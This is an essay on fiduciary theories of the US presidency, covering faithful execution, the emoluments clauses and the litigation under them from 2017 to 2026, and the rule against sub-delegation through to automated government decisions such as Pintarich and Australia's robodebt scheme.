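Bray and Miller reject the fiduciary reading of the Constitution as "bad fiduciary law and bad constitutional law", and they are suspicious of how convenient it is. When Barack Obama was President, some scholars used it to argue against his health insurance law, and under Donald Trump others used it to argue against self-dealing. *Faithful Execution* (2019) applies the duty to both Obama's plan to defer the deportation of some immigrant parents and Trump's travel bans. Bray and Miller have reason to worry if scholars can always get the result they already wanted, though constraining Presidents of both parties does not by itself make a rule suspect.

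Bray and Miller's first main objection is that supporters treat good faith as a fiduciary idea, although it is found in much of the law, including contract law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Our new brief on the President's duty of good faith performance* describes a brief in *U.S. v. Texas*, a case about presidential discretion, that interprets the word "faithfully" in the light of contract law. When a contract leaves a decision to one party, that party must make it in good faith, and the brief applies the same standard to a President exercising discretion under a statute. This argument does not require the President to be a fiduciary. Bray and Miller's objection therefore leaves the President with a duty of good faith, but it could undermine the case for applying the stricter rules that are special to fiduciaries, such as the rule in *Keech v. Sandford*, which applies even without fraud.

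They also argue that in 1789 there was no "fiduciary law" for the Constitution to adopt. Trusts, agency and bailment (looking after another person's goods) each had their own standards, defences and remedies. Some of these claims went to equity courts and others to common law courts, and a jury was not always available. A lawyer who wanted to apply the fiduciary law of 1789 to the President would have to choose one of these bodies of law and justify the choice.

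Some supporters avoid this difficulty by comparing the President to today's company officers, trustees and lawyers. Bray and Miller accept that a judge could make this comparison under some theories of interpretation, such as one that lets courts develop new duties for officials over time. But the supporters have mostly argued from how people understood the text at the founding, and rules that courts developed later cannot show what the words meant then.

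Bray and Miller complain that modern lawyers read figurative language too literally, in Plato as well as in Locke. English translations of Plato's *Republic* call the rulers "guardians", but the Greek word, *phylax*, had a wide range of meanings, and Homer used it for sentries. Greek had a more technical word for a joint guardian or co-trustee, which Plato did not use. They conclude that such language offers "moral guidance and political wisdom" but no duties that a court could enforce. They are probably right about Plato. But the case for reading the President's oath as fiduciary does not depend on him, because sheriffs who swore to execute their office faithfully meant those words literally.

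Leib and Kent replied in 2021 that Bray and Miller in effect demand that private fiduciary law and the law of public office be identical, and dismiss anything less as a mistake. Leib and Kent agree that a tax collector was never literally a trustee. But public office had its own enforceable law, under which an officer could lose his post for misconduct and the Crown, or sometimes a private litigant, could take him to court. The line between public and private was also less clear than it is now, since people regarded company directors in many ways as public officials. Leib and Kent tentatively suggest that private fiduciary law may have borrowed from the law of office as well as the other way round.

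This largely answers the objection about 1789, because the President's oath can carry the meaning that such oaths had in the law of office, whatever the state of trust law at the time. But it makes it harder to argue for striking down a pardon. A court will set aside a trustee's purchase of the cottage because equity provides that remedy, and a supporter who relies on the law of office has to find a comparable remedy there.

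Pat Gudridge, reviewing Bray and Miller for Jotwell in 2022, suggested a more modest use for private law. Courts have spent decades working out what duties directors and pension managers owe, often during takeover battles. Gudridge thinks constitutional lawyers may learn from that experience, provided they recognise that they are reasoning by metaphor.

### Motives and removals since 2024

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder for courts to enforce any duty that depends on a President's reasons for acting. It held that a former President has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. Courts may not consider his motives when deciding whether an act was official. Trump's discussions with the Justice Department about alleged election fraud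 were therefore official, whatever he hoped to gain from them.

Leib and Galoob argue that loyalty depends partly on a person's reasons for acting. If they are right, a court that may not ask about those reasons will miss many breaches. The ruling did not decide whether a President can pardon himself, because it concerned when prosecutors may charge a former President, not whether a pardon is valid. A judge could apply a flat ban on self-pardons without examining motives, since the names on the pardon show the conflict of interest. But a judge would have to examine motives to apply Leib and Shugerman's test for pardons of associates or their exception for good faith.

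In his later chapter *Good Faith in U.S. Constitutional Law* (2025), Leib defends a version of the theory that can survive such rulings. He concedes that the current Court gives only "irregular support for motivational inquiries", but he distinguishes the rules for how officials should behave from the narrower rules courts use to decide cases. A President can have a duty to act in good faith even if judges will not test whether he did because they doubt their ability to detect bad faith. To that extent the duty is close to what English lawyers called a political trust. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the chapter for Jotwell in April 2025, responds that judges presumed good faith partly because administrations of both parties followed ordinary procedures. He thinks courts should ask about motives more often when an administration stops following them.

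The two clauses also figure in a dispute about who controls the executive branch. Harvard Law Review's *President Trump in the Era of Exclusive Powers* (2025) observed that the Supreme Court had recently treated the President's control over the execution of the laws as exclusive, and that the second Trump administration was acting on that view. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these.

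Slaughter sued and lost by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the Take Care Clause, reasoning that a President cannot execute the laws alone and cannot answer for assistants he has no power to dismiss. Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the clause imposes a duty and grants no power. She cited the work of Kent, Leib and Shugerman, and quoted Shugerman's description of "faithful execution" as "proto-fiduciary" language that limited officials' discretion. She thought removal at will might be a good way to fulfil the duty, but said nobody at the founding took the clause to mean that Congress could never restrict removal. She accused the majority of turning the duty into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered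 independent* (2026) reports.

Private law has a similar problem. A trustee who hires a manager for the fund will want the power to dismiss him, and can fairly argue that a trustee without that power cannot answer for the fund. But if the settlor's terms allow dismissal only for neglect, the trustee must obey them. The justices disagreed about whether Congress, which creates the offices, may set such a term for a President. So a fiduciary reading does not settle the case until somebody decides who sets the terms of the trust.

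On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in her post while her own case continued. Trump had claimed cause for dismissing her. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court found the administration had failed to let her argue her case.

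## Emoluments clauses and other rules against profiting from office, 1787 to 2026

The duty of faithful execution is broad, and a judge enforcing it would have to decide what it forbids. The Constitution also has four narrower rules about money and office. The best known, the Foreign Emoluments Clause, bars anyone holding an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States from accepting presents, emoluments, offices or titles "of any kind whatever" from a foreign state unless Congress consents. An emolument is a profit or benefit that an officeholder receives, though lawyers have argued in court for years over how much the word covers.

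### Franklin's diamonds

When Benjamin Franklin left Paris in 1785 after more than eight years as an American envoy, Louis XVI gave him a miniature royal portrait set with 408 diamonds. Kings routinely gave departing diplomats such presents, and refusing would have been rude. But the Articles of Confederation, then the American constitution, forbade officials to accept presents from kings and did not mention congressional consent. Franklin put the gift before Congress, which let him keep it. In 1787 the drafters of the new Constitution kept the ban but allowed officials to accept such gifts if Congress consented. Edmund Randolph told Virginia's ratifying convention that a box from "the king of our allies" had helped to bring about the rule.

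The clause works much like the no-profit rule for trustees. Franklin had supported the French alliance all along, so it would have been hard to prove that he did Louis any favour in return for the diamonds. But nobody had to prove it, just as nobody had to prove fraud in *Keech v. Sandford*. A prosecutor in a bribery case, by contrast, has to prove a corrupt bargain. Under both the clause and the trustee rule, someone who discloses the benefit and obtains consent may keep it.

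The comparison is imperfect because the beneficiary is the public, and Congress consents on its behalf. The majority in Congress may belong to the President's party, but Congress has to act openly, and voters can punish members who agree too easily. Congress passed a statute in 1966 that consented in advance to gifts of small value, now a few hundred dollars. Officials may generally accept larger gifts only on behalf of the United States.

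### Rules that nobody can waive

| Clause | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Who can consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Emoluments | Anyone in an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States | Presents, emoluments, offices and titles from a foreign state | Congress |
| Domestic Emoluments | The President | Any emolument from the United States or a state, beyond a fixed salary | Nobody |
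| Ineligibility | Members of Congress, for the term they were elected to serve | Appointment to a federal civil office that Congress created, or whose pay rose, during that term | Nobody |
| Incompatibility | Members of Congress | Holding another federal office while they sit | Nobody |

Franklin also helped shape the Domestic Emoluments Clause, which fixes the President's salary for the whole term and bans other emoluments. Constitutional Accountability Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit under the clause, recounts that he and John Rutledge proposed the ban. Franklin had told the convention that Pennsylvania's colonial governors used their veto to extort money, so that no good law could pass without "a private bargain". The fixed salary prevents Congress from rewarding the President with a rise or punishing him with a cut, and the ban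 stops a state from buying his favour.

The Ineligibility Clause prevents senators from voting to raise an office's pay and then taking that office, but Congress has worked around it by lowering the pay again. When Barack Obama chose Senator Hillary Clinton as Secretary of State, the post's salary had risen during her term, so Congress cut it back to the old level. Some lawyers doubt that this satisfies the clause, because its text applies if the pay went up and makes no exception if it later comes down.

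In 1974 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the Incompatibility Clause bars members of Congress from holding commissions in the military reserves. The plaintiffs, who opposed the Vietnam War, could show only an injury shared by every citizen. They therefore lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered a harm that a court can recognise and remedy. Standing has also been the main obstacle in emoluments cases.

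### The price of a hotel room

During Donald Trump's first term, the Justice Department argued that "emolument" meant only compensation for services in an official or employment-like capacity, according to Midpage's summary. On this reading, a President may not take a salary for advising a foreign king, but he may rent a room in a hotel he owns to the king's ambassador at the ordinary rate. The ambassador's payment is not a present either, because he gets a room for it.

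Judge Peter Messitte of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this "cramped interpretation" in July 2018. He held that an emolument, in both clauses, is any "profit," "gain," or "advantage" that is more than trivial. Connecticut Public (2018) described the ruling as the first by a federal court to define the word. Another federal judge, Emmet Sullivan, also rejected the narrow definition in April 2019 (Larson 2019).

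The broad reading fits the words "of any kind whatever" in the foreign clause, but it causes problems for ordinary investments. Under the domestic clause, it would bar a President who owns Treasury bonds from receiving interest on them, and nobody could consent to an exception. Law&Crime's *Opponents of Trump's Miami 'library' ask judge* reports that the Justice Department made this argument in 2026, naming Obama and Joe Biden as bondholders. The Department added that under the broad reading George Washington would have openly violated the Constitution. In suits during Trump's first term, it had cited the building lots that Washington bought from the government in the new capital.

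The private no-profit rule offers a middle course, because it covers only gains that come from the fiduciary's position. Treasury bonds pay the same interest to everyone who holds them, so the interest a President earns on them does not come from his office, but some of the profits from a hotel he owns may. *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* (2026), a report by the campaign group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), quotes a foreign diplomat who thought it would be rude to tell the new President about staying at a competitor's hotel. However, neither clause expressly contains this limit, and a court that adopted it might have to find out why each guest had booked.

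### Whether the foreign clause covers the President

The domestic clause names the President, but the foreign clause does not. The legal scholar Seth Barrett Tillman has long argued that the foreign clause's phrase about offices covers only appointed officials, not elected ones. In 1791 Washington accepted a portrait of Louis XVI from the French ambassador without asking Congress. In 1793 Alexander Hamilton sent the Senate a list it had requested of people holding civil office under the United States, with their salaries, and he omitted the President.

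The evidence that the Foreign Emoluments Clause covers the President is stronger than the evidence that it does not. Randolph told the Virginia convention that a President who took emoluments from foreign powers could be impeached. Andrew Jackson submitted a gold medal from Colombia to Congress in 1830, and Martin Van Buren did the same in 1840 with presents from the Imam of Muscat. The Constitution repeatedly calls the presidency an office. It would also be strange to guard against foreign influence over a customs inspector but not over the commander-in-chief. The Justice Department did not dispute that the clause covers the President in the suits from Donald Trump's first term, and Judge Messitte held that it does.

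### Three lawsuits, 2017 to 2021

According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, federal officials had usually taken voluntary steps to comply with the clauses. Trump kept his hotels when he took office in 2017, and three groups of plaintiffs sued him.

CREW filed first, in New York, joined by people in the restaurant and hotel trade who said that Trump's properties were taking their customers. Judge George Daniels dismissed *CREW v. Trump* that December. JURIST's *Federal court dismisses lawsuit raising constitutional claims against President Trump* (2017) reports that he thought the plaintiffs had not properly shown which of Trump's actions caused their losses. ABA Journal's *Federal judge dismisses emoluments clause lawsuit against Trump* explains that he also thought the matter was for Congress. An appeals court revived the case in 2019, holding that competitors for the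 same customers had standing.

In *District of Columbia and Maryland v. Trump*, the two governments complained about the Trump International Hotel in Washington. Judge Messitte found that they had standing to challenge the hotel's operations, but not those of Trump's businesses elsewhere. A three-judge appeals panel ordered him to dismiss the suit, but the full court reversed that decision in 2020, by nine votes to six, and let the case continue.

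In *Blumenthal v. Trump*, more than 200 Democratic members of Congress argued that Trump had denied them their vote on whether to consent to foreign emoluments. This claim comes closest to alleging a fiduciary's failure to ask permission. Sullivan held that the members could seek an order against the President. TheBlaze's *Federal court hands President Trump another win in emoluments case* reports that the appeals court in Washington unanimously disagreed in February 2020. The court held that the members could not sue over an injury to Congress as a whole because they were not a majority of either house. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

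On 25 January 2021, five days after Trump left office, the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court rulings in the other two cases and ordered the cases dismissed as moot. Messitte and Sullivan had decided only that the claims could proceed, and no court had ruled on whether Trump violated either clause.

A private beneficiary would have fared better than the plaintiffs who sued Trump. A beneficiary can seek an account of profits without showing a loss, and a trustee cannot escape that claim by resigning. The plaintiffs had to show a loss, so enforcing a rule that protects the whole public fell partly to rival hoteliers. The plaintiffs also asked the courts to declare Trump's conduct unlawful and stop it, which became pointless once he left office.

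Blackman and Tillman, in *The Unresolved Threshold Issues in the Emoluments Clauses Litigation*, also argue that the plaintiffs were wrong to sue Trump in his official capacity and that no law gave them a right to bring such a claim. The first objection has some force, because an official-capacity suit is in substance a suit against the office, and Trump received the hotel's profits personally.

### A plane, a building plot and a stablecoin

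In May 2025 the Defense Department accepted a Boeing 747 from Qatar, worth about $400 million, for use as Air Force One. Congress did not vote to consent. The administration called the gift lawful because Qatar was giving the plane to the government and not to Trump, but Trump also said it would go to his presidential library after he left office. The administration's argument is good while the government keeps the plane, but weaker if a foundation run by the President's family ends up with it. It would also be difficult to find anyone with standing to sue, because the gift took no customers from a competing business.

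The library is the subject of *Sistrunk Seeds v. Trump*, which the Constitutional Accountability Center filed in Miami on 13 May 2026. Florida officials had given the library foundation a plot of Miami Dade College's land that local property experts thought would sell for more than $300 million. The terms require only that the site contain "components" of a presidential library, museum or center within five years, or that construction has begun by then. Trump has said the building is "most likely going to be a hotel", with an Air Force One 747 in the lobby. The foundation's trustees are one of his sons, a son-in-law and a lawyer who has represented him.

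The plaintiffs contend that a President can receive an emolument through relatives or a company he controls. Private law similarly treats a trustee who sends the profit to his own company. They also argue, in Constitutional Accountability Center's *Sistrunk Seeds v. Trump*, that other states must now compete with Florida's generosity or risk unfair treatment, which is close to what Franklin and Rutledge feared. For standing, however, they rely on more local injuries. Two live nearby and expect a tower to spoil their views, an urban farm wants to use the land, and a student at the college hopes to benefit from the farm.

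The Justice Department replied that none of the plaintiffs has standing and that, under their theory, Washington and every President with Treasury bonds would have been in violation. The defendants asked Judge Rodolfo Ruiz, a Trump appointee, to dismiss the case, and the plaintiffs filed their opposition on 15 September. As of mid-November, the Center's timeline showed no ruling.

On 22 October 2026 a shareholder of Circle, a cryptocurrency company, sued Trump in Washington under the foreign clause. The shareholder, named Greenberg, sued on Circle's behalf, though Circle said it had no part in the case. Henderson (2026), in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*, describes two transactions with World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm:

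- A company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.
- An Abu Dhabi state fund that Tahnoon chairs bought $2 billion of the firm's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold its value at one dollar.

Trump held no office when the parties agreed the share sale, four days before his inauguration in January 2025, so Greenberg stresses the money that arrived after he took office. According to a Korean account of the complaint, 채 (2026), *서클 주주가 트럼프를 고소했다…UAE 20억 달러 거래로 USDC가 밀렸다는 주장*, about $187 million of the first $250 million instalment went to Trump's side, but two related companies reported $263 million from the sale in 2025. Greenberg infers that the difference, roughly $76 million, came from the second instalment, due that July.

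To show harm to Circle, Greenberg points out that a stablecoin's issuer earns a return on the dollars that back it. If the fund had bought $2 billion of Circle's coin instead, Circle would have earned $70 million to $82 million a year, at a return of 3.5% to 4.1%. That is a more definite loss than most earlier plaintiffs could show, but it assumes that the fund would have chosen Circle and kept the coins in circulation. Circle would also have kept much less than that, because it spends about 59% of its revenue on distribution partners and transaction costs.

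Greenberg wants damages and the return of the profits, so Trump's departure from office would not necessarily end the case. His complaint, quoted in Esposito's *Trump Humiliated in Bombshell Crypto Lawsuit* (2026), accuses Trump of enriching himself from "the trust the American people placed in him". World Liberty says that it complies with all American laws, that nobody at the firm works for the government, and that Trump was not involved in the share sale. The White House also denies any conflict of interest, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

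CREW's report of 18 November 2026 alleges that Trump is violating both clauses even more than in his first term, when by its estimate he probably benefited from $13.6 million in payments from foreign governments. CREW has counted 60 visits by foreign officials to his properties in his second term. CREW has already sued Trump, and its claims depend heavily on the broad definition of an emolument. If the Justice Department's definition is right, foreign officials' payments for hotel stays are lawful, however often they visit.

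Two other cases test ways around the problem of standing. In one, Jeremy Bates sued Trump in April 2026 on behalf of the United States, much as a shareholder sues directors on behalf of a company. *Bates v. Trump* (Gibson 2026) lists claims for breach of fiduciary duty and a demand for the return of pay. The case was continuing in June. The approach is ambitious, since a court that accepted it might have to hear almost any citizen's complaint of disloyalty.

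In the other case, Trump himself sued the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, for $10 billion. He dropped the suit after a settlement, and had his Cabinet set up a $1.8 billion "anti-weaponization" fund. In July 2026 Judge Kathleen Williams found that he had acted in bad faith, according to News From The States' *Judge blasts Trump for using the presidency to 'manipulate' courts* (2026). Law360's *Trump-IRS Settlement Result Of Sham Suit, Judge Rules* reports that she found no genuine dispute, because Trump controlled both the agency and the Justice Department, and that she barred anyone from citing the deal. He was like the trustee who buys the cottage from his own fund. Williams could rule on his conduct because he had brought the matter before her court.

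### A public trust with a prosecutor

The Brennan Center's *The Emoluments Clauses, Explained* (2025) concludes that enforcing the clauses requires a new law. The Philippines has had much of what such enforcement needs for decades. Its 1987 constitution, adopted after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, declares that "Public office is a public trust" and makes betrayal of that trust a ground for impeachment. It also requires officials to declare their assets. An Ombudsman investigates and prosecutes them and a special anti-graft court tries them, so enforcement does not depend on a private party, such as a hotelier, suing over a loss.

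The Philippine constitution also says that delay cannot defeat the state's right to recover property that officials acquired unlawfully. Under an older statute, courts presume that an official acquired property unlawfully if it is manifestly out of proportion to the official's salary and other lawful income. In 2003 the country's Supreme Court used that presumption against the Marcos family. It compared some $658 million in Swiss deposits with the roughly $304,000 that Ferdinand and Imelda Marcos had earned in official salaries over two decades, and awarded the deposits to the state. The result resembles an account of profits, except that the government did not have to trace each dollar to a particular breach.

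These rules have also been enforced against other powerful people, with mixed results. The anti-graft court convicted a former president, Joseph Estrada, of plunder in 2007, but his successor pardoned him within weeks. In 2012 the Senate removed Chief Justice Renato Corona for failing to declare his assets fully. Six years later the Supreme Court ousted another chief justice, Maria Lourdes Sereno, by eight votes to six, over declarations missing from her years as a law professor. She had criticised President Rodrigo Duterte, he had called her an enemy, and his government's lawyer brought the case. The dissenting judges objected that only impeachment could remove her.

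## The rule that entrusted power may not be passed on, from Coke to automated decisions

A trustee can also fail the beneficiary without profiting, by letting somebody else do his job. Suppose the friend who holds the six-year-old's £300,000 tells his brother-in-law to invest the money as he likes. The friend has broken an old rule, even if the brother-in-law is honest and invests well. Lawyers call the rule *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that a person who holds delegated power may not delegate it in turn. Passing on discretion in this way is called sub-delegation.

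The main reason for the rule is that the settlor chose the friend. She trusted his judgement, and she may never have met the brother-in-law. Leib and Shugerman add that a trustee who hands over everything has in effect appointed his own successor without the usual safeguards, and that the trust may have to pay two people for one job.

The rule has always had exceptions. The settlor can expressly permit delegation. It is also allowed where it is customary, as when a merchant's agent uses a broker because everybody in that trade does, and where it is necessary, since few trustees can do without a lawyer or an accountant. Lawyers never found a clear line between the tasks a trustee could hand over and those he had to keep. Since the 1990s, American trust law has largely reversed the rule. A trustee may now delegate, and sometimes must if the work is beyond his skill. He has to take care in choosing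 the agent, setting the terms and reviewing the results. If he does, he is not liable for the agent's mistakes.

### Kings, legislators and Congress

In the thirteenth century the English jurist Bracton applied the maxim to judges who held power from the King. Sir Edward Coke, the judge and law reporter, recorded a ruling of about 1605 that the King could not give a private subject the royal power to excuse people from a penal statute. The judges reasoned that the realm had placed this trust in the King himself. Coke's report of *Combes's Case* (1613) gives a similar rule, that executors told by a will to sell land must do so themselves and not through an attorney.

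Locke applied the idea to the legislature in section 141 of the *Second Treatise*. He argued that the people gave legislators a power "to make laws, and not to make legislators", so legislators cannot transfer that power to anyone else, and only the people can choose who holds it.

The US Supreme Court applied the rule less strictly in *Wayman v. Southard* (1825). Congress had let the federal courts adjust the procedures creditors used to collect court judgments. Chief Justice Marshall accepted this, writing that Congress could not delegate "powers which are strictly and exclusively legislative", but could lay down a general provision and let others "fill up the details". He admitted that nobody had drawn the exact line between the two.

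### Willis and Carltona

By the Second World War, ministers held far more statutory powers than they could use in person. In 1943, lawyers found two ways to reconcile this with the maxim.

The first came from Willis, whose article *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* in the *Canadian Bar Review* treated the maxim as a presumption about what a statute means. When a statute gives a discretion to a named authority, a judge should read in the word "personally", unless the statute's language, scope or object suggests the words "or any person authorized by it". The presumption is strong when a testator picks a trustee. But Willis thought it "wears thin" when a statute names the Minister of Justice, because even the legislature knows that some unknown subordinate will do the work. The judge has to weigh the legislature's wish for the named authority's own judgement against its wish for government to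 run in its usual way.

In the cases Willis collected, English judges let an inspector of nuisances send someone else to buy food samples, because he had too many other duties to buy them all himself. But they did not let the General Medical Council leave the discipline of dentists to a committee, because that power mattered too much to the dentist and the profession.

Willis also explained when an authority can use someone else's work without delegating its power. The authority must control the actual decisions so closely that it "can be said to direct its own mind" to them. General control over the other person is not enough. In one case, a county council delegated its power by licensing a cinema on condition that it show only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors. In a later case, the same condition was not delegation because the council had reserved a right to waive it.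 The audience might see exactly the same films under both licences, so the second case seems to test who can make the final decision more than who actually assesses the films.

The second answer came from the English Court of Appeal in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*. A senior civil servant had requisitioned a food factory, and its owners complained that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that, constitutionally, the official's decision was the minister's own, and that a minister who left an important decision to somebody too junior would have to answer for it in Parliament. Molot, in *The Carltona Doctrine and the Recent Amendments to the Interpretation Act*, calls this a special exception for ministers and notes that judges, particularly in Canada, have since limited it.

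Accountability to Parliament gives a detained person little protection. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. A court convicted him twice for trying to escape. The law allowed an internment order if it appeared to the Secretary of State that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism, but a junior minister had made the order for Adams.

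In *R v Adams* (2020), the prosecution relied on *Carltona*, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. The legislation distinguished between making an order, which it gave to the Secretary of State, and signing one, which a junior minister could do. Detention without trial was also a grave step, and the judges saw no evidence that the Secretary of State would have been too busy to consider each case. This reasoning is closer to Willis's balancing than to Lord Greene's general rule. The court quashed both convictions. In 2023 Parliament passed a law that treated junior ministers as having had the power all along.

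### Whether Congress may delegate at all

Lawson and Seidman read the Constitution as a power of attorney and derive a much stricter rule from agency law. Congress is an agent of the people, an agent may not pass on discretion without permission, and they find no such permission in the document. According to *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), Lawson prefers the name "non-subdelegation" because the people made the first delegation. Leib and Shugerman recount how he and Seidman apply the rule to Captain Yates, whose conviction for throwing undersized fish overboard depended on a fishing regulation. Lawson and Seidman call the regulation "pretty obviously" unconstitutional, since Congress may regulate fishing but may not tell executive officials to do it instead. Their rule would also invalidate much of modern American law.

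Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley replied in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021) that the founding generation delegated freely. On their account, Locke and the founders objected to a legislature giving its power away permanently, but not to it letting someone else use power that it could take back. Private law does not allow an agent this defence. The friend would have broken the old rule even though he could dismiss his brother-in-law at any time. Whether Congress may delegate therefore depends partly on whether it is enough like a private agent for the rule to apply.

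The early statutes are the best evidence for Mortenson and Bagley. Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed several of them in a 2025 opinion:

- In 1789 Congress provided for the payment of military pensions under whatever regulations the President chose to make.
- In 1790 it allowed licences for trade with Native American tribes, under rules that the President would prescribe.
- In 1794 it let him impose an embargo whenever he thought public safety required one.

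Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that foreign affairs, pensions and patents were never strictly legislative matters. That accounts for some of the list, but he does not address the trading licences, whose rules bound private traders. The early Congresses plainly did not see themselves as agents who had to decide everything in person. Their statutes are weaker evidence on whether Congress could delegate the regulation of a whole industry.

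Leib and Shugerman take a middle position. They agree that the American doctrine has its roots in fiduciary law, but they stress that the rule against delegation was only a default, which settlors could and did change. Since the founders made the Constitution for "posterity", they think its trustees should benefit from later improvements in trust law. Their one exception is that the President, unlike a modern trustee who picks an agent carefully, remains liable for what the agent does, because the Take Care Clause makes him responsible for how others execute the laws. An originalist might object that the people have never amended the Constitution to change the default.

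### A phone charge and a tariff

The U.S. Supreme Court has not adopted the strict rule. Since 1928 it has asked whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle", and it has almost always found one. It found one again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a charge on American phone bills. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough money from phone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the FCC divides the programme's expected cost by the companies' expected revenue to set the rate. At a rate of 25%, a company expecting $100 million in revenue owes $25 million, which it may pass on to its customers.

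Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that this was a tax and that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and had done so here. The FCC may collect only what is "sufficient" and may subsidise only essential, affordable services that most households already have. She also thought requiring a cap would be absurd, because a law with a $5 trillion cap would meet the requirement while a law with tight limits in words would not.

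Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, knew of no case in which the Court had let an agency set the rate of a domestic tax. The rate here had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37%, though he conceded that this was partly because phone revenue had shrunk. Kagan calculated that the amount collected had grown only from an inflation-adjusted $7.4 billion in 1999 to $8.4 billion in 2024. Gorsuch's better argument was that members of Congress would never vote for the $5 trillion cap, because they would have to defend that figure to their constituents.

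The FCC had also passed some of the work to a private company, owned by an association of phone companies, which estimates the programme's costs. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, but in 1940 it allowed coal companies to propose prices that an agency could accept or reject. Kagan found the FCC's arrangement closer to the 1940 case. Consumers' Research complained that the agency rubber-stamped the company's figures. She replied that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that the agency might rarely change them because the two sides had already discussed them in private. Justice Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains any separate rule against delegating to private bodies.

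This is much like the cinema licence, where the council needed only to keep the final decision. Judges can apply this test, but it gives up much of the maxim's original purpose, which was to have the chosen person do the thinking rather than sign whatever someone else sent him.

All three main opinions accept that Congress must give more guidance when it confers more power, and lower courts are likely to develop this point, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation. The next large dispute, however, was about what a statute meant. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise the President to impose any tariffs. He had used it to tax goods from Canada, Mexico and China over illicit drugs, and most other imports over the trade deficit (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

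Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts presume that Congress keeps decisions of great political or economic importance for itself unless it clearly says otherwise. The law firm Dorsey notes that this part of the opinion is not precedent. The doctrine resembles Willis's presumption, and neither would stop a President from setting any tariff he likes if Congress plainly let him. Only a constitutional rule could do that, and the justices disagree about its basis. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Thomas suggested in his dissent that the bar on delegation rests as much on due process as on Congress's exclusive power to legislate.

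In 2025, Kavanaugh worried about delegation to agencies whose heads the President could not dismiss, because it left voters with nobody to blame. He suggested either applying a stricter test to those agencies or ending their independence. The Court chose the second in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It struck down most of the limits protecting such agencies, Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. Voters now know whom to blame, but the President also controls powers that Congress meant to keep independent of him.

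Kavanaugh thought the bar on delegation should be weakest in foreign affairs and national security, but abuse is a particular danger in these areas. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects Gorsuch's remedy.

### Letters that nobody decided to send

The rule in *Carltona* depends on somebody in the department having made a decision. In December 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich received a letter from the tax office saying it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest. A computer had produced the letter from details an official had entered into a template.

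In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest. The majority reasoned that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and no official had gone through that mental process. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal meaning of a decision had to keep up with government's use of machines, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that looked in every way like its decision. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

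The majority had a practical point, since otherwise an error in a template could cancel a large tax bill. But a person who receives an official letter cannot tell whether anyone thought about it. The requirement of a human mind protected Adams from a minister who lacked the power to detain him, while in Pintarich's case it meant the tax office was not bound by its own letter.

Legislatures can avoid the problem by treating a program's output as an official's decision. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treats each one as the department head's own. Its migration law does something similar for the minister, who may substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working properly. In Britain, a 1998 Act allows a computer to make social security decisions as long as an officer is responsible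 for its operation. In 2017, a British tribunal set aside a tax penalty because no human officer had imposed it. Parliament then legislated retroactively in 2020 to let the tax authority use a computer for anything an officer could do.

These statutes supply the express permission to delegate that the maxim has always allowed. Their deeming clauses establish whose decision it is, but do not alone require the care expected of an American trustee, who must choose an agent carefully and review the agent's work. Australia's "robodebt" scheme showed the danger of automating decisions without enough care. From 2015 an automated system calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight, and it demanded money that many of them did not owe. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated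 decisions, and the government began consulting on one the following year. Separate amendments to Australia's privacy law, passed in 2024, require agencies and many companies to disclose from 10 December 2026 when they use programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. The amendments do not specify whether a human mind must be involved in such a decision.

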